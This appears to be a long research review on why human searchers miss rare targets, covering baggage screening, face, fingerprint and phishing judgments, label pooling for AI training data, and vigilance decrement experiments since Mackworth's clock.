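If searchers miss rare targets because they use a stricter criterion for reporting one, they need a reason to expect more targets or to care more about missing one. Whoever runs the checkpoint must also be willing to accept more searches of harmless bags.

If rare targets fail to attract attention, searchers need reminders of what to look for. In their 2026 experiments, Becker and colleagues inserted probe trials containing known targets, and people found more of the real targets. Eye tracking showed that the probe trials drew attention to items resembling the inserted targets, but people did not inspect more items or change their criterion. A screener who often sees inserted guns may therefore get better at spotting guns but not explosives.

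When searchers' minds wander, it is reasonable to try making the work more engaging. If this helps by restoring attention, false alarms should fall along with misses. False alarms would rise if searchers instead became more willing to report a target.

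## Search for several kinds of target at once

Screeners search for guns, explosives, knives, scissors and oversized bottles at the same time. These targets vary in appearance, and some turn up far more often than others. Overall prevalence counts all the kinds together, so it can be fairly high even when one kind is almost never present.

Suppose a checkpoint bans ten kinds of item, and 200 of every 10,000 bags (2%) contain one. If one kind, such as a certain explosive, appears in only two of those 10,000 bags (0.02%), the other nine kinds appear in the remaining 198, an average of 22 bags each.

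A screener trying to get the most answers right would need far stronger evidence to report the explosive than to report anything else. If all 200 items were of the same kind, the image would have to be 49 times as likely to come from a bag with that item as from a harmless one. With two bags containing the explosive and 9,800 harmless ones, the ratio rises to 4,900 when those are the only alternatives. For a kind of item that appears in 22 bags, it is about 445. The screener should be equally ready to report both kinds only if missing the explosive is 11 times as bad as missing the other item.

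The overall hit rate would hardly show whether the screener was missing these explosives. If the screener finds 80% of the other items, the hit rate for all 200 items is 80.2% when both explosives are caught and 79.2% when both are missed. The screener would have to check 100,000 bags to encounter 20 of these explosives, enough for a rough estimate of how many the screener misses.

### Rare items in a phone game

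In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analysed millions of searches of simulated X-ray images by players of the phone game Airport Scanner. Medical Xpress reports 20 million searches, and the Association for Psychological Science reports about 200 million. Players detected 92% of the more common items but 27% of the rarest, which were the 30 illegal items that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

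According to Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013), half of the searches contained an illegal item of some kind. Players therefore had no long runs of empty bags to make them expect nothing, and Mitroff argues that neither general vigilance nor how often players responded can explain the result. The players missed 73% of the ultra-rare items, while volunteers in the 2005 laboratory experiment missed 7% of tools at the same overall prevalence.

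The detection rate closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, which accounted for about 92% of the variation between items. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold drop in frequency lowers detection by the same number of percentage points, so a drop from 0.2% to 0.02% would lower it as much as a drop from 2% to 0.2%. This is another reason to doubt that the low-prevalence effect levels off at 1%.

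Mitroff and Biggs see the same problem in breast screening. About 0.5% of mammograms show cancer, but fewer than 0.05% show one sign of it, a distortion in the structure of the breast tissue.

The game's main advantage is its large number of trials. Mitroff, Biggs and colleagues (2015), in *What can 1 billion trials tell us about visual search?*, present the game as a way to study questions that are intractable in a laboratory.

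But the researchers were analysing records of a commercial game, so they could not make the rare items common to see whether players then found them. Some rare items may have been harder to recognise, and players may have had little chance to learn what they looked like. *A high fidelity quantification of the time course of learning consolidation*, by Cox, Callahan-Flintoft and colleagues, describes a later dataset of about 15.7 million users and 3.8 billion searches, or roughly 240 searches per user. An item at 0.15% appears 0.36 times on average in 240 bags, so a player who searched only that many would probably never see it. Keen players would see it more often. Missing a bomb also had no consequences for players outside the game.

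### The same items, rare and common

A laboratory experiment can separate rarity from difficulty by making an item rare for some people and common for others. In *The influence of category representativeness on the low prevalence effect*, O'Donnell and Wyble (2022) did this with items that passengers may not carry onto a plane. They first asked 44 students to list such items in 45 seconds. Knives appeared on 23 lists, water bottles on 12, fireworks on two and petrol cans on none.

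Other students then searched 400 displays, each with four pictures, and had two seconds to say where the banned item was or that there was none. Half the displays contained a banned item. One group saw a knife in 180 displays and a petrol can in 20, while another saw the reverse. A second experiment did the same with water bottles and fireworks. The students found these shares of the items:

| Item | When common | When rare | Drop in percentage points |
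|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | 94.7% | 83.8% | 11 |
| Petrol can | 87.8% | 44.8% | 43 |
| Water bottle | 90.6% | 70.8% | 20 |
| Firework | 91.9% | 59.6% | 32 |

Every item was harder to find when it was rare, so rarity itself matters, and the results from the game are probably not due only to items that are hard to spot. Rarity reduced detection most for items that students seldom thought of. Petrol cans were somewhat harder to find than knives even when both were common, so rarity may not explain all of the difference between them. But fireworks and water bottles were about equally easy to find when common, and people still missed more fireworks than water bottles when both were rare.

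O'Donnell and Wyble suggest that people first prioritize the typical members of a category. Finding an item raises its priority for a while, and the priority of items that don't appear slowly decays. Each find also reminds people of the whole category, which helps typical members most. A knife would therefore keep some of its priority even when no knives appear, while a petrol can would depend more on recent sightings. Two pairs of items are a small basis for a general rule, but the result is worrying for screening because the most unusual threats may be both rare and low in screeners' priorities.

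### Specific items and broad categories

Radiologists often look for one specific thing but are also expected to report anything else that matters. A radiologist checking a chest X-ray for pneumonia should also report signs of lung cancer. In *How did I miss that?*, Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017) studied a laboratory version of this problem. People memorised three specific pictures, such as a particular rabbit, truck and spoon, and three categories, such as masks, furniture and plants, then searched displays for any of the six.

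When pictures and categories were equally common targets, people missed 9% of the specific pictures and 27% of the category members. In a second experiment, with 12 new people, Wolfe and colleagues varied the mix. Half the displays always contained a target:

| Categories' share of targets | Category targets missed | Specific targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37.5% | 5% |
| 50% | 23% | 9% |
| 80% | 14% | 17% |

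People missed both category targets and specific targets much more often as the targets grew rarer. Vagueness also contributed to the misses. When each type made up a fifth of the targets, people missed 37.5% of the category targets and 17% of the specific ones. A person reviewing an AI agent's proposals may face a similarly vague search, since harmful proposals can take many forms.

Wolfe and colleagues had predicted this from how people decide when to stop searching. People find a specific picture quickly. If those quick finds influence their quitting threshold, they may stop before they would have recognised a less familiar mask or chair.

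A third experiment allowed two targets in the same display. Finding a specific picture made people no less likely to find a category target, so they were not simply stopping after the first success. When a display held two category targets, people found both 57% of the time, compared with about 42% expected if each find were independent. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that finding one category target reminds people to look for others. The same pattern could also arise if some displays were easier than others, because both targets would be easier to find in those displays. Only 1% of the 1,800 displays each person searched contained two category targets.

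*The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* also identifies rarity as the most important factor in such misses, based on two online experiments. People were more likely to miss a rare target if its category was very different from that of the target they had already found. A reminder may therefore be of little help in finding targets of a very different kind.

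### The cost of looking for two things

Adding a second kind of target makes a search harder even if neither kind is rare. *The impact of relative prevalence on dual-target search for threat items* (Godwin, Menneer and colleagues, 2010) measured this added difficulty separately from the effect of rarity. Eighteen students searched X-ray images of 12 objects for metal weapons, for homemade bombs, or for both. A target was present half the time in every condition.

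Searching for both metal weapons and bombs made the students worse at telling targets from harmless objects. Their sensitivity (d′) averaged 2.4 for metal weapons alone and 2.2 for bombs alone, but 1.8 for both together. At those values, an observer with a neutral criterion would miss about 12%, 14% and 18% of targets. Rarity, by contrast, mostly makes people stricter about reporting a target.

Godwin and colleagues attribute the loss to where people look. Earlier eye tracking by Tamaryn Menneer's group had found that people searching for one target mostly look at objects that resemble it. With two unlike targets, they also waste time on objects that resemble neither. The size of the loss depends on how different the targets are. Guns and knives both show up blue in these X-ray images, while bombs show up orange, so people can search for guns and knives almost as if they were a single kind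 of target.

Godwin and colleagues also varied how often metal weapons and bombs appeared, using three groups of six students. For one group, metal weapons appeared in 45% of the images and bombs in 5%. For another, the percentages were reversed, and for the third, each appeared in 25%. Students missed more metal weapons at 5% than at 45%. The effect on bombs was clear only when the researchers combined errors and response times into a single score, which isn't surprising with such small groups.

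The groups had very different balances of weapons and bombs but did not differ detectably in their total errors or overall criterion, so a supervisor looking only at totals would have missed the problem. Godwin and colleagues suggest that people hold a separate criterion for each kind of target and raise it for the rarer one. The students were still looking for the rarer kind. If they had stopped altogether, they should have handled harmless images as quickly and accurately as when they searched for one kind, and they didn't.

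People also direct their attention towards the more common kind. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, volunteers watched arrays of discs that kept changing colour and pressed a key when one turned a target colour. With two target colours, they missed more of the rarer one. Adding discs hampered their search for the rare colour more than for the common one, which suggests that the common colour drew their attention more effectively. With only one target colour, making it rare still increased misses but did not make it draw attention less effectively.

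Adding common targets to raise overall prevalence is therefore a poor remedy. Peltier and Becker note that when Wolfe's group tried this in the 2007 baggage experiments, people did not find more of the rare targets. Added targets seem to help mainly when they resemble the rare ones.

Another option is to have different people look for different kinds of target. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes an experiment by Menneer and colleagues in which dividing the search this way led to fewer misses at low prevalence than having one person look for everything. This avoids the loss in performance from holding two unlike targets in mind, but each person still searches for a rare target, and someone has to pay for the extra searches.

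### Paying more for the rare kinds

A supervisor could also make the rare kinds of target worth more to the searcher. Each experiment in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* tested this with 36 people. They looked for three household objects, such as a kettle, a helmet and a hairbrush, and half the displays contained one of them. The most common object made up 70% of the targets, the next 20% and the rarest 10%.

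In one experiment, people earned seven points for finding the rarest object, two for the next rarest and one for the most common. They had to answer correctly within a second to earn anything, and each point gave them a ticket in a lottery for three £25 prizes. Because the rarest object was a seventh as common as the most common one but earned seven times as many points, someone who weighed frequency and reward equally should have looked for both with the same care. In another experiment, every object earned two points.

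People missed the rarest object most often under both pay schemes, but unequal pay narrowed the gap. The reported coefficients imply that with equal pay, the odds of missing the rarest object were about 7.4 times the odds of missing the most common one, compared with about 3.8 times with unequal pay. A sevenfold difference in frequency had a much larger effect than a sevenfold difference in pay. When all three objects were equally common and only the pay differed, the odds of missing the worst-paid object were roughly twice the odds of missing the best-paid one.

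The comparison between equal and unequal pay was exploratory, and different people took part in the two experiments. The stakes were also small, and larger rewards might have a greater effect. In some earlier experiments the paper reviews, people combined frequency and value about as well as an ideal observer. But most of the earlier experiments that paired rewards with rarity used only one kind of target, so people didn't have to divide their attention among several.

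The objects were also far more common than many real threats. Even the rarest appeared in 5% of displays, 250 times as often as the explosive at the imaginary checkpoint. The paper says airports or hospitals probably could not afford to pay for rare finds during ordinary work, and suggests awarding extra points for them in training instead.

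## Rare mismatches and frauds judged one at a time

A passport officer checks whether a traveller is the person in the passport photograph. The target is a mismatch, where someone is travelling on another person's passport. A baggage screener can miss a target by ending the search before inspecting it, but the officer has only one photograph and one face to compare, though they may still look too briefly. If people miss a larger share of mismatches when mismatches are rare, ending the search too early is therefore unlikely to be the main reason.

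### Faces on identity cards

Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger tested this in 2014 by showing people a photograph of a face next to an identity card and asking whether both showed the same person. When mismatches were rare, people missed 45% of them, according to Papesh's Scientific American article *How Hard Is It to Catch a Fake Passport?* Two later summaries of the study give slightly different figures, but in both the miss rate roughly doubled when mismatches were rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) gives miss rates of nearly 50% when a tenth of the pairs were mismatches and 25% when half were. *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching* (Davis, Dray and colleagues, 2021) gives 45% and 20%.

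*You shall not pass* (Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues, 2020) reports that people with unlimited time for each pair kept missing rare mismatches, even when they were told to deliberate or could reconsider their first answer. Hasty key presses, which explained many misses in Fleck and Mitroff's easy searches, therefore explain little here.

An earlier study had found no such effect. In 2010, Markus Bindemann and colleagues gave people 50 pairs of faces. For one group, 24 of the first 49 pairs were mismatches, and for the other group none were. The last pair was a mismatch for everyone, and the group that had seen no earlier mismatches detected it at least as often as the other group. The result was the same when people could lay the faces out as cards and compare them repeatedly.

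Weatherford and colleagues think the choice of pairs hid the effect. The final pairs had an average similarity rating of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for the earlier mismatches. People who had seen 24 obvious mismatches may have expected the next one to be obvious too, and mistaken a subtle one for a match. Each person also contributed only one answer to the comparison. Nobody received feedback after each pair on whether their answer was right, which later turned out to matter a lot.

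Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018), in *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching*, tested feedback directly and found that the mismatch rate affected people's answers only when they received feedback on each trial. In a second experiment, rarity changed the criterion but not sensitivity, as it usually does in visual search. In sessions of 200 pairs, people who saw few mismatches were already reluctant to report one by the second quarter.

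Weatherford and colleagues found much the same. They gave 83 students 100 pairs each, with mismatches at 10%, 50% or 90%. Some students received feedback after every pair, some only after errors and some never. The mismatch rate changed the pattern of errors in both groups with feedback but had no detectable effect in the group without it. They then repeated the experiment with 85 students, using selfies instead of studio portraits. Without feedback, the mismatch rate again had no detectable effect on errors, but this time it did affect the criterion. Only about nine students saw each combination of mismatch rate and feedback, so a moderate effect could easily have been missed. In both experiments, people were also worse at telling matches from mismatches when mismatches were rare, a loss of sensitivity that the pooled search experiments don't show.

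### Fingerprints and phishing emails

A larger study of fingerprint comparison gave a clearer result. In *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification*, Growns and Kukucka (2021) had 287 people judge 100 pairs of prints each. Matches made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the pairs, and half the people received feedback after each pair. People who received feedback overlooked more matches when matches were rare and declared more false matches when non-matching pairs were rare, but neither effect appeared without feedback.

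A false match can implicate an innocent person. Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, measured how often people made this error, in about 220 people who all received feedback. Roughly half were forensic science students. If the target is a non-matching pair, the results were:

| Share of pairs that did not match | Non-matching pairs missed | Matching pairs wrongly flagged |
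|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 29% |
| 10% | 70% | 13% |

By a rough calculation from these averages, sensitivity (d′) fell only slightly, from about 0.7 to 0.6, while the response criterion (c) rose from about 0.2 to 0.8. The students were as susceptible as the untrained people.

The prints were so hard to tell apart that examining them did not improve overall accuracy. When a tenth of the pairs did not match, people were right about 81% of the time, but they would have been right 90% of the time if they had called every pair a match.

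Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock reported a similar effect for phishing emails in 2018. People in a simulated clerical job each handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were most likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Each person at that rate received only three attacks, so a single mistake changed their miss rate by 33 percentage points.

Sawyer and Hancock concluded that a better spam filter makes the remaining attacks more likely to fool the reader because they are rarer. The filter is still worth having. If it cuts attacks to a twentieth of their previous number and the remaining ones succeed twice as often, a tenth as many attacks succeed.

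### When rarity makes people flag more

In 2018, David Levari and colleagues reported the opposite effect. They showed people dots ranging in colour from purple to blue and asked whether each dot was blue. As the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, people began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. People also widened their idea of a threatening face or an unethical research proposal when these became rare. Levari and colleagues named this *prevalence-induced concept change*. A reviewer who behaved this way would flag more borderline cases as bad ones became rarer.

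Nobody in the dot experiment received feedback, and Lyu, Levari and colleagues suspected that this explained the difference (*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, 2021). They recruited 60 people online and analysed the answers of 51. Each person judged two series of 600 dots, one with feedback after every dot and one without. Each dot appeared for half a second, and the person pressed one of two keys, for "blue" or "not blue". In each series, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range. After that only 10% did, and nobody announced the change.

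After blue dots became rare, people given feedback called fewer dots blue, whatever the shade, but the same people called more dots blue without feedback. Sensitivity stayed about the same in both series, so rarity had shifted their criterion for calling a dot blue in opposite directions.

Lyu and colleagues attribute this to what people can notice about their own answers. Suppose someone recognises 84% of blue dots and wrongly calls 16% of the others blue. In 100 dots at 50% prevalence, they answer "blue" 50 times and make eight errors of each kind. At 10% prevalence, using the same criterion, they answer "blue" about 23 times, with 14 false alarms and fewer than two misses. A person with feedback learns that nearly all their errors are now false alarms, and becomes stricter about answering "blue". A person without feedback notices only that they are answering "blue" less than half as often,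 may suspect they have become too strict, and starts answering it more readily.

A second experiment tested 48 people on shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded. People who began without feedback widened the target category when targets became rare, as happened with the dots. People who had just finished the series with feedback did not, and seemed to keep the stricter criterion they had learned in that series.

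Removing feedback does not always reverse the effect. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, tested this in a search for a T among Ls, with a target in 80% or 20% of the displays. With feedback, 106 people missed more targets when they were rare. Without it, 98 other people showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms when targets were rare. In the face and fingerprint experiments, removing feedback mostly made the effect disappear. This may be because whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact, whereas the boundary between purple and blue is partly a convention, which people can shift without being wrong. The boundaries of "unethical" and "harmful" are also partly conventional.

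### What an unaided reviewer resembles

Results from people who got no feedback may not apply to a reviewer who never hears whether each decision was right. Those people mostly did not miss more targets when targets were rare, and some flagged more. But many of them could not tell how rare the targets were, while a reviewer at work usually has a fair idea.

Knowing the rate may be enough to produce the low-prevalence effect. Davis and colleagues gave 769 people 50 pairs of faces each without telling them how many were mismatches. Those of ordinary ability were, unexpectedly, more accurate when one kind of pair was rare. In a second experiment, the researchers told 841 people the rate, and the usual low-prevalence effect appeared. The second group was better at recognising faces than those of ordinary ability in the first, so this difference may also help explain the results.

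*An analysis of face matching accuracy and related variables* reports contrary evidence. In one experiment, awareness of the mismatch rate weakened the low-prevalence effect, and a meta-analysis found no significant effect of the mismatch rate on accuracy.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from students who had sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blasts" and non-cancerous cells. The students knew the share of blasts before each block of images and received no feedback after the practice blocks. They missed more blasts as blasts became rarer, and at 10% prevalence they missed 51.1% of them. So the low-prevalence effect can be large without feedback when people know that targets are rare.

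Weatherford and colleagues point out that people who check IDs, like baggage screeners, hear more about their false alarms than about their misses. This may make ID checkers adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a mismatch. The shape experiment also suggests that people trained with feedback on rare targets may bring a strict criterion to the job.

An unaided reviewer who knows that targets are rare therefore probably misses more of them, as the people with feedback did. The opposite effect is more likely when targets become rare without the reviewer realising it. Both claims are inferences, because none of these experiments gave people feedback on their false alarms alone.

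### Pooling several people's judgments

Taking a majority vote among several reviewers can reduce misses, but it can increase them when targets are rare. Companies that pay people to label training data for AI often use this method. Epping and colleagues tested it on the students' answers by drawing seven judgments at random for each blood cell. Voting reduced the miss rate at 25% and 50% prevalence. At 10%, the miss rate rose as the number of judgments per image increased from one to seven.

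Voting makes the more common answer win more often, so it reduces misses only when each person catches more than half of the targets. Suppose seven people judge each image independently. If each misses 30% of targets, a majority misses only about 13%. If each misses 51.1%, as with blasts at 10% prevalence, a majority misses about 52%. Real judgments also aren't independent. People who all expect few targets lean towards the same answer, so their errors coincide and a vote cancels out fewer of them.

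Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. They divided 290 users among four groups. In every group, about two-thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of these showed blasts. Users received feedback on the remaining third, in which blasts made up 20% of the images for two groups and 50% for the other two. In each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other gave a probability on a slider.

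When blasts made up 20% of the known images, individual users missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the images without feedback and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. When half of the known images showed blasts, users missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer. The feedback may not fully explain this difference, because the change also raised the share of blasts among all the images a user saw from 20% to about 30%, which could reduce misses on its own.

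Pooling nine yes-or-no answers from the 20% group left 28% of blasts undetected. Image classifiers trained on these pooled labels missed 24%, so they reproduced most of the human bias. Averaging nine probabilities worked better, because an annotator who answers 45% shows doubt that a plain "no" would hide.

The lowest miss rate in the 20% groups came from correcting the probabilities afterwards. The correction uses the images with known answers to fit two numbers, α and β, in this formula:

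ln(corrected odds) = α × ln(original odds) + β

Epping and colleagues first applied it to each user separately, which raised individuals' miss rate to nearly 60%. When only one cell in five is a blast, an accurate probability exceeds 50% only if the evidence is strong, so a cut-off at 50% rejects many real blasts.

Averaging the corrected probabilities still left about 55% of blasts undetected, and the averages were now consistently too low. When nine people's average was between about 29% and 43%, roughly three-quarters of the images were blasts. An average doesn't reflect how several people's moderate suspicions can add up to strong evidence.

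A second correction, fitted to the averages, fixed this. With α at 1 and β at 1.7, for example, it raises an average of 36% to about 75%, so the cell now counts as a blast. The miss rate fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. The fair baseline for this miss rate is the 28% from pooled yes-or-no answers, because the first correction had caused many of the misses that the second removed.

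The correction worked because the annotators' probabilities still separated blasts from other cells fairly well, even where a 50% cut-off gave the wrong answer. It could not recover a target that everyone confidently judged harmless. Fitting the formula also requires enough known targets. The experiment drew on 116 images of known blasts, and if only one case in 1,000 were a target, collecting that many from ordinary work would take about 116,000 cases.

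## Experiments on long watches since the Mackworth clock

In the Second World War, British radar observers flew over the Bay of Biscay for hours, watching a screen for the rare blips that German submarines produced. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the observers were well trained and clearly motivated, but they missed more and more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

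Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface like a clock hand. It took one step every second and occasionally a double step, which the observer had to report. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives 12 double steps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 in half an hour, so at most about 1% of the pointer's movements were targets.

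In a two-hour watch, detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Experiments with other tasks often show an earlier drop. The National Academies cite a 1974 estimate that the decline is complete after 20 to 35 minutes and that at least half of it occurs in the first 15. In very demanding tasks, the decline can begin within five minutes.

Some of Mackworth's observers had to listen for a telephone while they watched the clock. They did worse than usual for the first hour. Then a message came urging them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. A half-hour break also restored performance, so observers were still able to see double steps after an hour on watch. Other observers had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to expect more double steps at that point, but this made no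 difference.

### What gets worse during a watch

J. Mackworth and Taylor found in 1963 that time on watch lowers sensitivity, while Broadbent and Gregory found that it only makes people stricter. Which effect appeared seemed to depend on the task. Klein and Feltmate describe a later experiment in which J. Mackworth had people look for an occasional brighter flash in a series of flashes. Their sensitivity (d′) fell when the flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. The *event rate* is the number of cases, harmless or not, that arrive per minute.

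A faster stream can also make targets rarer, which complicates the comparison. Thirty targets an hour make up 10% of cases at five cases per minute, but under 2% at 30 per minute. Several researchers therefore added targets to the faster streams to keep prevalence constant. People still did worse with faster streams, according to the National Academies. They also did worse when cases came at irregular intervals, perhaps because they could not rest briefly between them.

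In 1979, Raja Parasuraman reported that a faster pace lowers sensitivity only when the task also relies on memory. Listeners heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, so they could judge each burst on its own. Others heard a tone every time and listened for a slightly louder one, so they had to compare each tone with their memory of the usual loudness. About one sound in 15 was a target at both speeds.

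Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, as they do when people become stricter about what they report as a signal. Sensitivity fell only in the group that had to remember the loudness and heard 30 sounds a minute.

A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues, which Klein and Feltmate summarise, found a less tidy pattern. It covered 138 conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition, See and colleagues took the drop in sensitivity from the first part of the watch to the last and divided it by the random variation in the scores. The average was 0.71. In tasks that depended on how something looked or sounded, the averages were:

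| Type of judgment | Low event rate | High event rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything needed is in front of the observer | 0.91 (7 conditions) | 0.74 (30 conditions) |
| Observer must remember a standard | 0.38 (15 conditions) | 0.72 (45 conditions) |

See and colleagues concluded that sensitivity declines in many kinds of watch. Under Parasuraman's rule, only the 0.72 should be well above zero. Speed did matter when people had to remember a standard, but sensitivity also fell in tasks that didn't require them to remember one. The 0.91 deserves less weight than the other figures because it comes from only seven conditions.

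The 0.71 probably overstates the effect because its divisor leaves out stable differences between people. For the same reason, it isn't comparable with the criterion shift of 1.80 that Caruso and colleagues found for rare targets. More seriously, observers on long watches make hardly any false alarms, which can make a stricter criterion look like a loss of sensitivity.

David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek demonstrated this problem in 2016. People watched a series of words for the names of four-legged animals. One group saw these targets among the names of everyday objects. Another group also saw the names of creatures without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets. When the researchers counted every response, sensitivity appeared to fall in both groups. When they compared only responses to the four-legged animals and the similar creatures, sensitivity stayed the same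 and people became less willing to report a target.

Fraulini and colleagues (2017) disputed both the theory and the methods behind this argument. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues left out much of the earlier research, and think rejecting every reported loss of sensitivity is unwarranted. Recognising the name of an animal is also very different from hearing a faint change in loudness, so one experiment with words isn't enough to establish what happens on a sonar watch.

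### Learning how rare the targets are

People may become stricter because they begin a watch expecting too many targets. As they learn how few there are, they demand more evidence before reporting one. This part of the vigilance decrement would then be a low-prevalence effect that develops during the watch, even though prevalence stays the same.

Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), in *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, tested the effects of target rarity and time on watch together. Five groups each did a 40-minute watch. A row of six discs appeared every two seconds, and people looked for rows in which one disc was slightly larger than the others. These targets made up 2%, 6%, 18%, 24% or 36% of the rows, depending on the group, so the 2% group saw about 24 targets in 1,200 rows and the 36% group saw about 432.

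People caught a larger share of targets when targets were more common, but they also raised more false alarms. Prevalence changed their criterion rather than their sensitivity. As the watch went on, hits and false alarms tended to fall, but sensitivity did not decline overall. The criterion became somewhat stricter, especially at the lower prevalences. This fits the idea that people were correcting their expectations, since those who saw the fewest targets probably had to correct theirs the most.

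In 1964 and 1967, Colquhoun and Baddeley had also varied the prevalence of targets during practice. The National Academies report that people who practised with frequent targets later did better than people who practised with rare ones, whatever the prevalence in the watch itself. But if targets are rare in the watch, people who practised with frequent ones have more to unlearn, so an experimenter who gives people many targets in practice may exaggerate the decline that follows.

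A. Craig looked for signs of this adjustment in 30 published studies. At first, people tended to report more targets than there were. They then reported fewer, until the number of reports roughly matched the number of targets. Psychologists call this *probability matching*.

Suppose 40 of every 2,000 bags contain a weapon and a screener has a d′ of 3. If the screener flags 60 bags, about 32 of them contain weapons. If the screener becomes stricter and flags only 40, about 28 contain weapons. The hit rate falls from about 80% to 70%, although the screener can distinguish weapons from harmless objects as well as before.

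Expectation can't explain the whole decline, because a rest restores performance without giving anyone a reason to think targets have become more common. Mackworth's danger-zone warning gave people such a reason but didn't help, though they may not have believed it.

In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025) had 56 people watch a stream of grey images that usually lasted 0.8 seconds and respond to any that lasted 1.2 seconds. Each person did the task with targets making up 10%, 15% and 20% of the images. Over time, people detected fewer targets, their criterion became stricter and their measured sensitivity fell. Skinner and colleagues conclude that modest changes in prevalence do not remove the decline. But even their lowest prevalence was five times that of Baddeley and Colquhoun's rarest condition, so the experiment provides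 little evidence about truly rare targets.

### Telling lapses from lost sensitivity

Lapses of attention could also have caused the fall in d′ in that experiment, since they lower d′ even when perception is unchanged. A hit rate and a false-alarm rate are too few measurements to estimate the criterion, sensitivity and lapse rate separately.

McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, solved this by varying the strength of the evidence. They plotted how often people reported a target at each strength, which gives an S-shaped *psychometric curve*, and compared the curves for the first and last parts of the watch.

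Suppose a screener has to flag every blade longer than 6 cm, and a curve plots the percentage of blades flagged at each length. If the screener becomes stricter about what counts as too long, they may not flag most blades until the length reaches 7 cm, and the whole curve shifts toward longer blades. If sensitivity drops, the screener confuses more blades just above and just below the limit, so the curve becomes less steep. If attention lapses, the screener misses even some machetes, and the top of the curve no longer reaches 100%. If the screener also flags some bags at random during lapses, the bottom of the curve rises above zero.

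McCarley and Yamani tested 99 young adults and found all three changes: a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. Later studies have supported the first and third but not the second:

- Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, applied the method to existing data from 553 people. An earlier analysis of these data had found a loss of sensitivity, but the curves pointed to lapses instead, as Klein and Feltmate recount.
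- Gyles, McCarley and Yamani (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, found a stricter criterion and more lapses, but no strong evidence for or against a loss of sensitivity.
- Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, attributed most of the decline to the criterion and lapses in a replication they had registered in advance.

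In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) report the largest new experiment, which was designed to produce a loss of sensitivity. They had 356 people judge whether the gap between two small marks exceeded a size held in memory. The marks appeared in flickering noise, with a new pair 40 times a minute, so the task combined the memory load and speed that Parasuraman had identified. People became stricter and lapsed more often, but the data gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. McCarley and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study and traced its apparent loss of sensitivity to a flaw in the statistical model.

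Given these results, many of the apparent sensitivity losses in See and colleagues' meta-analysis were probably caused by lapses or a stricter criterion. Researchers can't easily check this because most of the older experiments did not vary the strength of the evidence in this way.

The decline may also be smaller when people judge meaning rather than appearance. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, asked people to imagine they were guarding a computer network. Every 1.5 seconds they saw a set of four numbers and had to judge whether together the numbers indicated an attack, as 20% of the sets did. The researchers analysed data from 180 people.

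The hit rate fell by only about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute watch, and that drop could have been due to chance. The estimated lapse rate in the model rose from about 5% to 7% of cases, but people also became better at judging the numbers, which partly offset the extra lapses.

Lapses also caused few misses because people seemed to answer "attack" often during them. The model estimated that they did so in about 70% of lapses early in the watch and 56% late in it, so lapses caused them to miss about 1.5% of attacks at first and 3% by the end. Someone who is daydreaming would be unlikely to press a key that often, so the model's "lapses" probably include careless answers too.

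People's criterion did not change in this experiment. They had practised with attacks half the time, so on the expectancy account they should have become stricter during the watch. But the instructions told them that attacks would now be less frequent, and they may have adjusted before they started. An uninformed group would have shown whether the warning made the difference. The watch lasted twelve minutes, far shorter than a radar patrol, so the result doesn't rule out a larger decline later.

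### Why attention drifts

Expectancy explains why people become stricter, but not why they stop paying attention. According to *resource theory*, which Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews defended in 2008, the decline occurs because watching is hard mental work that uses up the capacity for attention faster than the brain can replenish it.

Grier and colleagues note that people doing vigilance tasks report a heavy mental burden on a standard workload questionnaire. Tasks that load memory can also produce a steeper decline. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) cites an experiment in which accuracy fell more over time when people had to remember locations than when they had to remember something else.

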